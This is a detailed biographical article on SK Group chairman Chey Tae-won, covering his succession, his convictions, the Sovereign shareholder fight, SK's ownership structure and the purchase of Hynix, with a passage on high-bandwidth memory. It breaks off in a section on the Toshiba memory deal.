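# The career of Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group and of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry

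## Education, first posts and the succession of 1998

Chey Tae-won (born 3 December 1960 in Suwon) is a South Korean businessman who heads SK Group, the country's second-largest conglomerate after Samsung. The group refines oil, runs South Korea's largest mobile network and, through the chipmaker SK hynix, makes stacked memory chips that feed data to AI processors. Since 2021 he has also chaired the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry (KCCI), the country's largest business association. He joined SK as an heir, since his uncle had founded the group and his father ran it for 25 years.

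### What a group chairman is

SK is a chaebol, a South Korean group of legally separate companies that one family controls. Each company, called an affiliate, has its own shareholders, accounts and board, which elects a representative director to act for the company in law. The group as a whole has none of these. Nobody elects the group chairman, and the title belongs to whoever the family, the affiliates' executives, the government and the press treat as the group's head. His instructions matter because the controlling shareholder decides who sits on the affiliates' boards, through shares held directly and through other affiliates.

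Chey's standing in an SK company can differ greatly from his formal office there. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a prospectus for a share sale in the United States, lists him as "Chairman" among the managers who are not directors, with responsibility for "Visionary Stewardship". An independent director, Seung Beom Koh, chairs the board, and Nohjung Kwak is chief executive. Chey therefore has no vote on the chipmaker's board, although he is famous for owning the company. He holds a legal office at the top of the group, as representative director of SK Inc., the holding company (a company whose main business is owning controlling stakes in others). The distinction between standing and office is important to the events of 1998, when control of SK and the title of group chairman went to different men.

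### The group he inherited

Chey Jong-gun, Tae-won's uncle, founded Sunkyong Textile in 1953, in the aftermath of the Korean War. The Asia Business Daily's *Gathering at Seonhyewon in Samcheong-dong* credits the firm with Korea's first textile export, to Hong Kong in 1962. Chey Jong-gun then expanded into the firm's supply chain by building acetate and polyester plants, and bought the Walkerhill Hotel in Seoul. By then Sunkyong was a business group, and it kept the Sunkyong name until 1998.

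The founder died of lung cancer in 1973, aged 47, with no son ready to succeed him. His eldest son, Yoon-won, was studying in the United States, the second, Shin-won, was in the Marine Corps, and Chang-won was still a child, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Chang-won, the Trusted Person for Choi Tae-won, as SK's Closer* (Choi and Chey are two spellings of one surname). The founder's younger brother, Chey Jong-hyun, took over, which moved the leadership to his branch of the family.

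Jong-hyun made the two purchases that turned a textile maker into a conglomerate. In 1980 Sunkyong acquired Korea Oil, a refiner, and renamed it Yukong. Polyester comes from petrochemicals, so a fibre company with a refinery controls the whole chain from crude oil to cloth. The second purchase, Korea Mobile Telecommunications in 1994, was unrelated to textiles. SK Telecom's company history traces that business to a car-phone service that opened in 1984 with 32 employees and 250 million won of capital. By the end of 1998 it had almost six million mobile subscribers and annual revenue of about 3.6 trillion won, according to SK Telecom's *Form 20-F/A* (2003), an annual report to the US securities regulator.

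*SK chief toasts 25 years, backs battery, pharma and chip* (Jin, 2023) notes that most of the business stayed in South Korea despite this growth. Its two main parts were the refiner, by then called SK Corp., and the phone company, SK Telecom.

### Physics, economics and a doubtful doctorate

Chey earned a bachelor's degree in physics from Korea University in 1983, then studied economics at the University of Chicago. His biographies differ on whether he received a doctorate there. SK's American website and CAPS's *Chey Tae-Won*, a profile from a philanthropy research centre, say he holds a PhD in economics. World Economic Forum's *Chey Tae-Won* lists only "PhD course completion", dated 1989. KoreaWho's *Chey Tae-won*, an entry in an online directory of prominent Koreans, says he completed an integrated master's and doctoral programme, which leaves unclear whether he received the doctorate.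 Other accounts say he did not finish it.

Chey most likely completed his doctoral coursework in 1989 and holds no PhD. The World Economic Forum's version, which lists only the coursework, is the best supported. Korean CVs distinguish between completing the courses for a doctorate and receiving the degree, and "course completion" is the usual English for the first. A translator or press office could easily turn that phrase into "PhD", but it is much harder to see why someone with a Chicago doctorate would let a profile list only the coursework. Neither SK's website nor CAPS gives a year for the degree or mentions a dissertation. The World Economic Forum's wording also fits the accounts in which he did not finish, since completing the courses without submitting a dissertation does not earn a doctorate.

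### First posts, 1991 to 1997

He joined the family business in 1991. After that the biographies diverge on almost every title, and even successive versions of one profile do not match:

- CAPS has him starting in 1991 as managing director of Yukong, the refiner.
- KoreaWho's version of July 2025 starts him as a director in Sunkyong's corporate planning office, then moves him to Sunkyong America as executive director and to Yukong as managing director.
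- KoreaWho's version of January 2025 leaves out both the planning office and Yukong. Chey begins as a department head at "SK Trading", becomes a director of SK America, and returns to SK Trading as an executive director.
- KoreaWho has also published a version in which he enters SK Trading as a manager and later becomes vice chairman as well as chief executive of SK.

SK Telecom's 2003 filing deserves more trust than any of these, because a company answers to a regulator for what it files and Chey was on SK Telecom's board at the time. It lists four earlier posts: director and then, presumably, managing director of Sunkyong Ltd.; managing director of Yukong and head of its "Integrated Network Team"; and managing director in charge of business development in the group chairman's planning office. KoreaWho, by contrast, still named him as chief executive of SK hynix in January 2026, although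 the company's prospectus lists Kwak in that job.

Some of the conflict probably comes from differences in naming. Sunkyong Ltd. was the group's trading company, so "SK Trading" is likely the same employer under a later name, and "director", "executive director" and "managing director" are different translations of a few Korean executive ranks. The filing confirms the planning office and Yukong, which the January 2025 profile omits. It does not mention the American subsidiary, which every KoreaWho version includes.

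The order of the posts is harder to establish because the filing has no dates. Its entries for other executives seem to list jobs from latest to earliest. If Chey's does too, he began in his father's planning office, as in the July 2025 profile, but then went to Yukong before the trading company. This evidence is weak, and he may still have started at Yukong, as in the CAPS version.

The three dated KoreaWho profiles at least agree that Chey became chief executive of "SK" in 1997. This must mean the refiner, since he was its chairman a year later. He was 36 and had worked in the group for about six years. Two of the four posts in the filing were in planning or new networks, and none of the biographies lists him as running a plant or a large operating division before 1997.

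### The succession, August and September 1998

His father, Chey Jong-hyun, had been ill for some time. A photograph in Jin's article shows him at a business federation meeting in 1997, breathing through a respirator after lung cancer surgery. He died on 26 August 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, when other large Korean groups were closing or selling companies.

Tae-won was Jong-hyun's eldest son, but he was not the only plausible heir. Jong-hyun had succeeded his brother, the founder, whose sons were then too young or too far away to take over. By 1998 those sons were grown, and the eldest, Yoon-won, could have argued that the leadership should return to the senior branch. By the family's account, he supported Tae-won instead. The Asia Business Daily's article on Chang-won reports that Yoon-won willingly agreed to the succession because he thought highly of his cousin's ability.

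This story is convenient for the man who won. The newspaper printed it 25 years later as something "known", without a document or a named witness, and Yoon-won had died by then. The cousins' later conduct supports it. No public fight over the succession followed, which is unusual enough among chaebol families to count as evidence. Chang-won built a separate domain around SK Discovery, a second holding company in which he owns 40.2% of the ordinary shares, and he holds no shares in SK Inc. The cousins may have agreed on who would run what, or the division may have developed gradually afterwards.

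Chey took office on 1 September 1998, six days after his father's death. He was 37, but most Korean accounts give his age as 38 because they subtract the year of birth from the current year, a common way of counting age in Korea. The company he took over was the refiner, SK Corp. Baek, in *SK chief Chey Tae-won marks 25 years in office*, describes the post as chairman of "SK Inc.", but the holding company of that name did not exist until 2007.

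### Chairman of SK Corp., or of SK Group?

Most short biographies say Chey has been chairman of SK Group since 1998. Tokyo Forum's *CHEY Tae-won* calls him chairman and chief executive of the group, "a position he has held since 1998", and Kim (2023), in *SK Group commemorates chairman's 25th year since inauguration*, writes that he became chairman that year. But in June 2003, when a Seoul court convicted ten SK executives over an accounting fraud, the Taipei Times (2003) called Chey the group's "owner" and another defendant, Son Kil-seung, its chairman. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, identified Chey as chairman of SK Corp. and Son as chairman of SK Group.

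Son, born in 1941, was a professional manager, a career executive from outside the owning family. He had joined SK Telecom's board in 1994, the year Sunkyong bought the company. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Sector Personnel Season Highlights SK CEO Appointment Results* dates the joint leadership of SK by family members and professional managers to Jong-hyun's death in 1998. A fairly safe inference is that this arrangement made sense then because the heir was 37 and had been a chief executive for about a year, the economy was in crisis, and Son was 57 with a long career behind him.

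The posts that SK Telecom listed in 2003 indicate how the two men split the work. Son was full-time chairman and chief executive of SK Telecom, and also representative director of the trading company (renamed SK Global) and of SK Shipping. Chey was chairman and chief executive of SK Corp. and representative director of The Contents Company and Wider Than.com. Son also sat on SK Corp.'s board and Chey on SK Telecom's, both as non-executive directors. In practice Chey ran the refinery, while Son ran telephones, trading and shipping and spoke for the group as its chairman.

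Chey had the stronger position, although both men were chairmen. SK Corp., which Chey chaired, owned 20.8% of SK Telecom, which Son chaired, and this was by far the largest single holding. Chey personally held 100 SK Telecom shares and Son held none. Chey's authority came from the chain of shareholdings beneath him, while Son needed the family's continued confidence to keep his.

Son stayed on as chairman after the 2003 convictions because he received a suspended sentence, but a second case ended his chairmanship. In early January 2004 he was jailed on charges of embezzlement and tax evasion, after prosecutors had begun investigating illegal corporate money in the 2002 presidential election. Business Recorder's *SK Group inaugurates new management body* (2004) reports that SK then apologised and made a five-member "consultation panel" the group's highest decision-making body. The panel consisted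 of Chey, two more members from SK Corp. and two from SK Telecom, one of them Chey's first cousin Pyo Moon-soo.

In February SK Corp.'s board decided to drop Son as a director and have Chey lead the board as chief executive. Business Recorder's report on the decision still called Son the chairman of SK Group and Chey its owner. Later that month, both men also offered to leave SK Telecom's board, according to RCR Wireless News' *Four SK Telecom directors offer to resign* (2004).

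The description "SK Group chairman since 1998" gets Chey's title wrong. From September 1998 he was chairman of SK Corp. and head of the family that controlled the group. Son was group chairman until his arrest, and Chey cannot have held that title before 2004. The description is more accurate about who had final authority, because the shareholdings favoured Chey throughout, but it credits him alone with five years of decisions that he shared with Son, an older and more experienced manager.

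### The size of SK in 1998

SK was the fifth-largest group in South Korea when Chey took over. Baek reports that it had 41 affiliates, about 23,000 employees and 37 trillion won in revenue. Jin and Daum News' *SK Group Chairman Chey Tae-won celebrates 25 years of leadership* (2023) give a lower revenue figure of 32.4 trillion won. The Daum article draws on industry sources and the Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator.

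The higher revenue figure is probably right. Jin also reports 1998 exports of 8.3 trillion won, or 22% of revenue, which implies revenue of nearly 38 trillion won. If revenue had been 32.4 trillion, the share would have been 26%. A Shanghai Forum speaker profile gives revenue of $28.6 billion for the same year, which is about 40 trillion won at the 1998 average rate of roughly 1,400 to the dollar, or about 34 trillion at the year-end rate of about 1,200. Jin and Daum News agree on total assets of 32.8 trillion won.

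## How he kept control of SK

In 1998 the title of group chairman and control of the shares went to different men. The affiliates' directors and executives handle daily management, which is separate from both. Chey went to prison twice and could manage very little from there, but he came back both times because nobody had outvoted him in the meantime, although a foreign fund came fairly close in 2004.

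### The SK Global fraud and the share swap

The first crisis began when SK Securities, the group's brokerage, lost heavily on derivatives deals with the American bank JP Morgan before 1997. Both sides sued. The legal scholar Hwa-Jin Kim (2009) recounts in *The Case for Market for Corporate Control in Korea* that SK Global, the trading affiliate, brought in an overseas subsidiary to help settle the dispute. A civic group, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, considered this illegal and filed a complaint with prosecutors. SK Global then turned out to have falsified its accounts, a fraud the Taipei Times puts at US$1.3 billion.

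Chey's second legal problem concerned his own shares. South Korea was reinstating a ceiling on how much the companies in a large group could invest in other companies, and he feared that this would cost him control of SK Corp. Much of his influence there came through SK C&C, an IT services affiliate in which he was the largest shareholder. In 2002 he therefore traded his shares in the Walkerhill hotel company for SK C&C's shares in SK Corp., so that he held the votes himself. The hotel company was unlisted, so its shares had no market price, and prosecutors argued that the swap had overvalued them at SK C&C's expense.

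Prosecutors detained Chey in February 2003, and in June a Seoul court sentenced him to three years in prison. The other nine defendants received suspended sentences. Shares in SK Corp., a refiner, rose by the daily limit of 15% to 11,700 won. An equity strategist told the Taipei Times that punishing fraud would lower the risk of investing in Korea. SK Corp.'s directors were due to vote that Sunday on a bailout of SK Global, and investors may also have hoped that the board would offer less while Chey, the company's owner, was in jail.

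He left custody seven months after his detention in February and about three months after the verdict. In June 2005 the Seoul High Court upheld the conviction but suspended the sentence. The Supreme Court confirmed that ruling in May 2008, and President Lee Myung-bak pardoned him in August. The Supreme Court's decision made the pardon possible, because a South Korean president can grant this kind of pardon only after a conviction is final.

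### The contest with Sovereign, 2003 to 2005

The scandal drove SK Corp.'s shares down to 6,100 won. At about that time, the company was worth less than 40% of the SK Telecom shares it owned, according to an analysis by the finance professor Sang Yong Park, cited by Hwa-Jin Kim. A buyer could get a stake in the country's largest mobile network at a steep discount, and a stake in the largest refinery at no extra cost. Sovereign Asset Management, a fund owned by two brothers from New Zealand, bought nearly 15% of SK Corp. in the spring of 2003 and became its largest shareholder.

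Sovereign called for Chey's removal, arguing that a man convicted of fraud should not run a listed company and that SK Corp. needed directors who did not answer to him. SK's defenders replied that the fund was a speculator with no plan for the business, and that a foreign investor was threatening the country's energy supply and, through SK Telecom, its main phone network. Sovereign never published a plan to manage the company, which let the press question its motives.

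SK's most effective defence was its own stock. Treasury shares, which a company has bought back and holds itself, carry no votes until someone else owns them. Late in 2003 SK Corp. decided to sell 13.2 million of them, 10.41% of the company, to financial institutions friendly to management. Sovereign asked the Seoul District Court to stop the sale because it would dilute the fund's votes just before a shareholders' meeting. The court refused on 23 December. It held that a company may sell treasury shares even during a fight for control, unless it originally bought them to entrench its management or controlling shareholder, and it treated the sale as a business judgment for the board. Korean courts did not all agree. Kim notes a lower-court decision against a sale to a controlling shareholder, although courts generally allowed sales to friendly third parties.

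At the annual meeting in March 2004, Sovereign proposed its own outside directors and tried to introduce cumulative voting, which helps minority shareholders win a seat by letting them cast all their votes for one candidate. Sovereign lost by 51.5% to 39.5%. Kim credits the result to small shareholders and the National Pension Service, the state pension fund. Their votes were necessary, but the treasury shares probably mattered about as much. If the institutions that bought the 10.41% all voted with management, those shares accounted for most of the 12-point margin.

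In the autumn, Sovereign demanded an extraordinary meeting to vote on barring anyone with a criminal conviction from the board. SK refused because shareholders had already rejected much the same proposal and the next annual meeting was close. A court again sided with the company. Chey's seat was up for a vote at the annual meeting in March 2005. He won with more than 60% of the vote and did not need the treasury shares. Sovereign sold all its shares in July at a profit of about 1 trillion won.

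The fund then bought into LG, another chaebol, and left Korea altogether six months later. Sovereign could have wanted both better governance and a profit, though its exit looks bad for an investor that claimed to care about governance. SK Corp.'s shares were cheap largely because investors distrusted the people running the company, so a fund that made them behave better could expect to profit as the price recovered.

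Kim concludes that SK's leaders behaved better, and that the threat of a takeover was an important reason. SK Corp. gave outside directors a majority on its board, and the group did the same at unlisted affiliates, where the law did not require it. Kim also quotes the finance professor Hasung Jang, who said that Sovereign had achieved in a year what the government could not in many years. The timing supports this, but Kim lists other motives too. The group was in public disgrace, and visible reform could help a chairman who was still on trial.

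Park's evidence from the share price is weaker. SK Corp.'s shares rose much faster than those of other refiners, and he saw no explanation except the takeover threat. But SK Corp.'s shares had crashed in an accounting scandal, so they had further to recover than its competitors' shares, with or without Sovereign. The larger problem for Kim's conclusion came to light after the article appeared in 2009. Chey went back to prison over transfers of money out of two SK affiliates in 2008, when the reformed boards were already in place.

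### The holding company and the merger of 2015

In April 2007 SK announced that it would convert to a holding-company structure, a change that made another contest like Sovereign's much harder to win. In July SK Corp. split into SK Inc., which kept the stakes in other affiliates, and SK Energy, which took the refinery. Each shareholder received shares in both. SK Inc. then offered new shares in exchange for SK Energy shares. Outside investors had little reason to trade shares in an oil business for shares in a holding company, but SK C&C had reason to make the exchange and ended up with a far larger share of SK Inc. than it had held in SK Corp.

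Holding-company conversions like this were common. By Hwa-Jin Kim's count, they accounted for eight of the 18 tender offers in South Korea in 2007. The government encouraged them because a single holding company is easier to understand than a web of affiliates that own one another. Kim cautions that the resulting company may be impossible to take over for as long as the controlling shareholder wants to keep it.

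SK's structure was unusual because Chey controlled the holding company, SK Inc., through an IT services company, SK C&C, and owned almost nothing in SK Inc. directly. In August 2015 SK C&C absorbed SK Inc. and took its name, and his shares in SK C&C became about 23% of the merged company. The merger went ahead even though the National Pension Service, whose votes had helped him in 2004, opposed it because it thought the exchange ratio was unfair to SK Inc.'s shareholders. When the merger gave Chey a direct stake in the group's top company, he was still in prison and had no seat on its board.

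His stake has since shrunk. In 2018 he gave relatives about 3.3 million shares, worth nearly 1 trillion won. By October 2026 he held 17.8%, and the sale described below cut that to 15.5%.

### How much of SK hynix is his?

Chey's stake in SK hynix is indirect, held through SK Inc. and SK Square. He owns 15.5% of SK Inc., which owns part of SK Square, an investment company that SK Telecom split off in 2021. SK Square is the largest shareholder in SK hynix. *SK하이닉스, 자사주 40조원어치 내달 5일 전량 소각* (권, 2026) gives SK Square's stake as 20.00%. This would rise to about 20.67% after SK hynix cancelled 23.7 million treasury shares, as planned for 5 November 2026, because SK Square would still own 146.1 million shares of a smaller total.

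SK Inc.'s stake in SK Square was about 30% at the split, and SK Square has raised it slightly since by cancelling some of its own shares. At 30%, Chey's economic interest, meaning the part of SK hynix's value that belongs to him through the chain, is:

0.155 × 0.30 × 0.2067 = 0.0096, or just under 1%.

If the middle stake is 33%, Chey's indirect share of SK hynix is 1.06%, still about 1%. If SK hynix paid 100 won in dividends and each company above it passed on its full share, about one won would reach him.

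His influence over the chipmaker is much greater because votes do not shrink in this way. The largest shareholder at each level usually decides who sits on the board of the company below, provided the other shareholders remain dispersed. Chey's 1% interest therefore lets him direct a block of more than 20% of SK hynix. Critics of chaebol ownership usually object to this gap because a controlling shareholder who bears 1% of a loss has less reason to avoid it than one who bears all of it. The gap is wide even for Korea. Kim cites research showing that controlling families owned, directly and indirectly, an average of 29.51% of their listed companies and had 8.42% of the cash-flow rights.

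### The second conviction, 2013 to 2015

In January 2013 a Seoul court sentenced Chey to four years for embezzlement and jailed him immediately. It found that he had diverted 46.5 billion won from two affiliates in 2008 to a firm that invested in stock futures and options. Chey denied embezzling the money and appealed twice. In February 2014 the Supreme Court upheld his sentence and a 40-month sentence for his younger brother Chey Jae-won, the group's vice chairman. The Taipei Times said that judges had often suspended the sentences of business leaders in recognition of their contribution to the economy. They had done so for Chey in 2005.

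He gave up his directorships after the Supreme Court's ruling, so for more than a year he held no legal office in the companies he controlled. Short biographies leave out this gap. The World Economic Forum's profile, for example, lists him as chairman of SK hynix continuously since 2012. SK had bought that company while prosecutors were investigating him.

While both brothers were in prison, SK was run by the affiliates' chief executives and the SUPEX Council, the committee in which they coordinate the group. Kim Chang-geun, a professional manager, had become the council's chairman in December 2012, a few weeks before the verdict. As president of SK Corp., he had been Chey's co-defendant in 2003 and had received a suspended sentence. Business associations asked the government to free Chey, arguing that a group without its owner could not make large investments. SK hynix nevertheless earned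 record profits in both 2013 and 2014. This shows that the affiliates could operate for two and a half years without Chey, but it does not prove that he was dispensable, since the chip market was strong and the largest decision, to buy the chipmaker, had already been made.

President Park Geun-hye pardoned Chey in August 2015, with well over a year of his sentence left. In 2016 he became chairman and chief executive of SK Inc., so he again held the company's top formal post as well as his shares.

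### The SUPEX Council and the family

The council has kept its role since his return. It consists of representatives of 20 affiliates, according to 钛媒体's *SK集团会长崔泰源长女将进入集团最高顾问委员会*. KED Global's *SK Chair Chey calls on cousin for help in group management* describes it as an advisory group that sets strategic direction, while Jo (2026), in *SK bets on AI with new overseas hubs, younger executives*, calls it the top decision-making body and "de facto control tower". Both descriptions can be true. Legally, the affiliates' boards make the decisions and the council can only advise, but a chief executive who owes the job to the controlling shareholder is unlikely to ignore its advice.

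For years professional managers chaired the council, until Cho Dae-sik stepped down in the December 2023 reshuffle and Chey's cousin Chang-won replaced him. Six months later Chey's younger brother Jae-won became head of SK Innovation, the energy company that owns the struggling battery maker SK On. Daum's *Younger brother of SK chief Chey named head of SK Innovation* describes this appointment as part of a strategy to strengthen family control through the council, but also reports simpler explanations, that he had founded the battery business or that he was taking responsibility for its losses. Whatever the motive, the two appointments reversed the pattern of 2013, when the family was absent and hired managers ran the group.

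### Control in late 2026

In October 2026 Chey announced he would sell 1,653,924 SK Inc. shares for 944 billion won to raise cash for a divorce settlement he is still contesting in court. *SK chairman to unload $700.8 mil. stake in holding firm* (Nam, 2026) reported that he would remain the largest shareholder with 15.5%. The sale went through on 2 November and left him with 11,321,548 shares, according to a company filing reported in *최태원, SK㈜ 주식 9440억원어치 매각 완료…재산분할금 마련* (박, 2026).

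That article puts his holding after the sale at 23.20%, which cannot be his alone. If 11.3 million shares are 15.5% of SK Inc., 23.20% would be about 17 million. The figure almost certainly includes his relatives' shares. *최태원, SK㈜ 지분 9440억원어치 매각…지분율 15.5%로* (박, 2026), an article on the original plan, gives a similar figure of 22.9% for Chey and related parties together.

*최태원, SK 주식 165만3924주 매각···재산 분할 대금 확보* (강, 2026) reports that a fund of the Dell Technologies founder's family bought part of the block. The rest, worth 400 billion won, went into a three-year price return swap with Korea Investment & Securities. The broker pays for the shares now, and when the swap ends the two sides settle the difference between that price and the market price. Chey would keep the gain or loss on these shares for three years, although he no longer owns them. An SK official said that the sale did not change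 the group's governance. This is right for now, because no rival holds a comparable stake, but Chey has less room for another sale of this size.

He is also losing the defence that worked in 2003, which was to sell treasury shares to friendly institutions in an emergency. An amendment to the Commercial Act now generally requires companies to cancel treasury shares, with exceptions that shareholders must approve. SK Inc. is unusually exposed to the change, since it held about a quarter of its own shares at the end of 2024. Cancelling them would raise Chey's percentage of all shares but not his share of the votes, because treasury shares carry no votes. If the treasury holding is still that large, his 15.5% of all shares already gives him about 21% of the votes, and his family's 22.9% gives it about 31%.

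Chey turned 66 in December 2026, and his succession is unsettled. In an October 2023 interview, he said he had a plan for who would lead the group if something happened to him but was not ready to disclose it, The Asia Business Daily reported. *Chey Yoon-jung joins SK's top council as chairman's succession plan takes shape* (Lee, 2026) connects that plan to the promotion of Chey's eldest daughter on 3 December 2026.

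Chey Yoon-jung joined the council's global R&D support team, a staff unit, and did not take one of the seats that belong to the affiliates' representatives. *최태원 회장 장녀 최윤정 수펙스 합류* (한, 2026) reports that she entered SK Biopharmaceuticals in 2017, became a vice president there at the end of 2023 and has also worked on growth projects at SK Inc. since 2024. These jobs have given her management experience, and the council post adds a view of the whole group but gives her no votes. Her father's remaining stake is worth about 6.5 trillion won at the average price of the November sale, about 571,000 won a share, and an heir would owe inheritance tax on it at a top rate of at least 50%. Unless the heirs can find the cash elsewhere, they would have to sell part of the stake that gives the family control.

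## The companies he bought, and how the purchases turned out

Chey's most profitable purchase by far has been the chipmaker Hynix, now SK hynix. SK Telecom bought 146.1 million shares in February 2012, when nobody else would bid for the company, and Chey still controls those shares through SK Inc. and SK Square. Two later chip deals took years to pay off, and his investments in batteries and hydrogen lost a lot of money.

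### Why nobody else bid for Hynix

Hynix nearly collapsed in 2001, and its banks took shares in exchange for debt it could not repay. They tried for years to sell the company. Buyers stayed away mainly because a memory-chip maker has to invest heavily every year, even when it loses money. SK Telecom's *Form 20-F* (2013) gives Hynix's net losses as 4.7 trillion won in 2008 and 333 billion in 2009. Hynix earned a record 1.04 trillion won in the third quarter of 2010, then lost 563 billion in the same quarter of 2011.

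Chey was interested in semiconductors before the sale, and in 2010 he started a study group in Seoul with experts in the field, according to Asia Economy's *Behind SK Hynix's Record Performance Was 'Choi Tae-won's Tenacity'*. His father had also tried to enter the industry, but gave up after the second oil shock. The same article puts Hynix's losses at the time at around 200 billion won a year, which makes the purchase look riskier than it was. But Hynix made a large profit in 2010 and lost only 56 billion won in 2011.

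Chey's colleagues still had good reasons to object to buying Hynix. Hwang's *Acquisition of Hynix for National Economy"... SK Smiles at Chey Tae-won's Foresight* reports strong opposition inside SK to paying about 3 trillion won and then spending several trillion more on factories every year. LG, GS and Hanwha, three other chaebol, did not even want to be named in rumours about the sale. SK Telecom also had a poor record abroad, having lost money in China, Vietnam and the United States. LightSquared, an American wireless company in which it invested about $60 million in 2010, later went bankrupt.

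According to the account SK officials gave Hwang, Chey told his executives that Samsung could stay on top only if the second-ranked chipmaker was also Korean. SK Telecom's chief executive, Ha Sung-min, gave a simpler reason in 2011, saying that the Korean phone market was saturated and the company needed to grow elsewhere.

SK Telecom was the only bidder for Hynix at the deadline on 10 November 2011, because STX, a shipbuilding group, had dropped out. Prosecutors were already investigating Chey for embezzlement, and some observers expected SK to withdraw as well. Park Jung-ho, an SK Telecom executive, told reporters that the company had gone ahead after "a heated debate" (Kim Yoo-chul, *SKT to go ahead with Hynix deal*).

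### What SK Telecom paid

The deal had two parts. Hynix issued new shares to SK Telecom, and the creditor banks sold it some of their own:

- 101.85 million new shares at 23,000 won each: 2.343 trillion won
- 44.25 million existing shares at 24,500 won each: 1.084 trillion won

SK Telecom paid a total of 3.427 trillion won for 21.05% of the company. The first sum, 68% of the total, went into Hynix as new capital and was about four times Hynix's loss in the latest quarter. The second went to the banks. The money bought SK Telecom control and also covered part of the investment that had scared off other buyers.

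The final price was 52 billion won lower than announced. Telecompaper's *SK completes acquisition of 21% stake in Hynix* gives a total of 3.375 trillion won, or an average of 23,099 won a share. The November agreement had left room for a reduction, because due diligence and price negotiations with the creditors were still to come (The Korea Times, 2011). Hynix's board had already fixed the price of the new shares, so the reduction most likely applied only to the banks' shares. If so, the banks received about 23,300 won a share, roughly 5% less than they had first agreed.

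Chey became chairman and joint chief executive of Hynix when the purchase was completed. He said he planned to expand in non-memory chips, such as phone processors, because memory was less profitable and more volatile. The credit-rating agency Fitch saw no significant operational benefit in combining a phone company with a chipmaker, as Kim Yoo-chul reported in *Chey talks change as SK finalizes Hynix takeover*. Fitch raised Hynix's rating but took a less favorable view of SK Telecom.

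Fitch was right that there would be little synergy between SK Telecom and SK hynix, and SK Telecom eventually moved the chipmaker into SK Square. Chey's plan for non-memory chips did not work out either, because SK hynix's success came from memory chips.

### High-bandwidth memory and the results of 2026

A modern processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so it spends time waiting. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait. It is a stack of memory chips connected by electrodes that run through thousands of microscopic holes drilled in the chips. The stack sits right beside the processor and has many more connections to it than ordinary memory has. SK hynix says one stack of the current generation, HBM4, moves 2 terabytes of data a second.

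SK hynix sold its first HBM in 2013, but demand was low until AI developers began buying processors in bulk. In June 2022 it started mass production of HBM3, which went into Nvidia's H100, the processor used for much of the first boom in generative AI. JPMorgan estimated SK hynix's share of the HBM market at 55% in 2024, against 40% for Samsung, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* (2025).

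In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, a margin of 80%. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that operating profit was more than seven times that of a year earlier. Long-term agreements already cover over half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. 박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'* that the company had 98.7 trillion won more cash than debt at the end of September.

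HBM accounts for only part of this. AI data centres also need ordinary server memory and storage, and all of it is scarce. *SK 하이닉스 2Q26 Conference call* (2026), a broker's note from SK증권, shows the average price of the company's DRAM, the type of memory used in computers and in HBM, rising 64% in the first quarter of 2026 and another 29% in the second. Shipments were flat in the first quarter and grew 9% in the second. Most of the growth in DRAM revenue in the first half of the year therefore came from higher prices, which would have benefited any large memory maker.

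SK hynix is paying a third-quarter dividend of 20,000 won a share, so SK Square will receive about 2.9 trillion won. That is 87% of what SK Telecom paid for the whole stake.

### How much of the credit is Chey's?

Most accounts of Chey's foresight come from people who work for him, and they appeared after the purchase had succeeded. Hwang's sources in 2021 were SK officials. Asia Economy relies partly on Nohjung Kwak, SK hynix's chief executive. A Tom's Hardware article sponsored by SK hynix credits Chey's "conviction" for investments in a technology that Hynix began developing in 2009, when Chey had no connection to the company.

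SK hynix itself dates its HBM work to that year, almost three years before the takeover. By 2010 Hynix had agreed to develop the memory with the American graphics-chip maker AMD, which wanted it for video games. So the engineers had chosen the technology and found a customer while the banks still owned the company.

The takeover probably helped them. Hynix was losing money again in late 2011, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports growing doubts inside the company about an expensive project with no sales. Development sped up after SK arrived. Kwak says SK raised investment in 2012 while most chipmakers cut theirs by more than 10%. Kim Yoo-chul wrote in February 2012 that Hynix's planned spending for the year had gone up from 4.2 trillion won to 5 trillion, which supports Kwak on this point.

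Chey's role in what followed is much harder to trace. He was in prison when the first HBM came out in December 2013, and still there in June 2015 when AMD launched the first graphics card to use it. The card sold poorly. The second generation of HBM went worse. Samsung supplied the memory for Nvidia's first big AI processor in 2016, while SK hynix struggled to pass its customers' quality tests. Myeong-jae Park, the head of HBM design, recalled that people openly described his department as "somewhere off the beaten path". Chey was back in charge of the group by then, so any special conviction he had about HBM did not protect the team's standing.

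The recovery began with the third generation, HBM2E. To package the stack, the engineers began injecting a liquid protective material between the chips instead of using a film. The liquid carried heat away better and made mass production easier. They also formed a task force across departments and adapted designs to each customer. Kwak credits Chey's contacts with a "decisive role" in the AI business, but the meetings Asia Economy lists, including those with the heads of Nvidia and TSMC, took place in 2024, two years after HBM3 went into the H100.

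Park Jung-ho also has a claim to credit for the Hynix deal. Euromoney's *Park Jung-ho* calls him "Korea's Mr M&A" and credits him with leading that deal and two others described below. According to Hwang, Park designed the structure of the acquisition, but only after Chey had persuaded him that it was a good idea.

Chey deserves most of the credit for the decision to buy Hynix. The best evidence is that Fitch, an outside observer, cited "the chairman's strong desire to expand into manufacturing" in 2012, before anyone knew how the purchase would turn out. He went ahead when every other bidder had dropped out, and as controlling shareholder he could have stopped the deal at any point. He also deserves credit for keeping up investment in a bad year. Credit for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) belongs to the engineers, and Chey wasn't planning for it when he bought the company. An owner who keeps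 a chipmaker well funded has a better chance of benefiting from such a discovery, but the size of the reward was largely luck.

### Toshiba, Siltron and Intel

SK hynix was strong in DRAM but weak in NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. It tried to fix this with two of its next deals. In 2017 it joined a group led by the American investment firm Bain Capital that bought Toshiba's memory business, now called Kioxia. SK hynix invested 395 billion yen, about 4 trillion won. The investment gave it a stake in a leading NAND maker and helped keep that company away from competitors, but the terms limited its voting rights and its access to Kioxia's technology.

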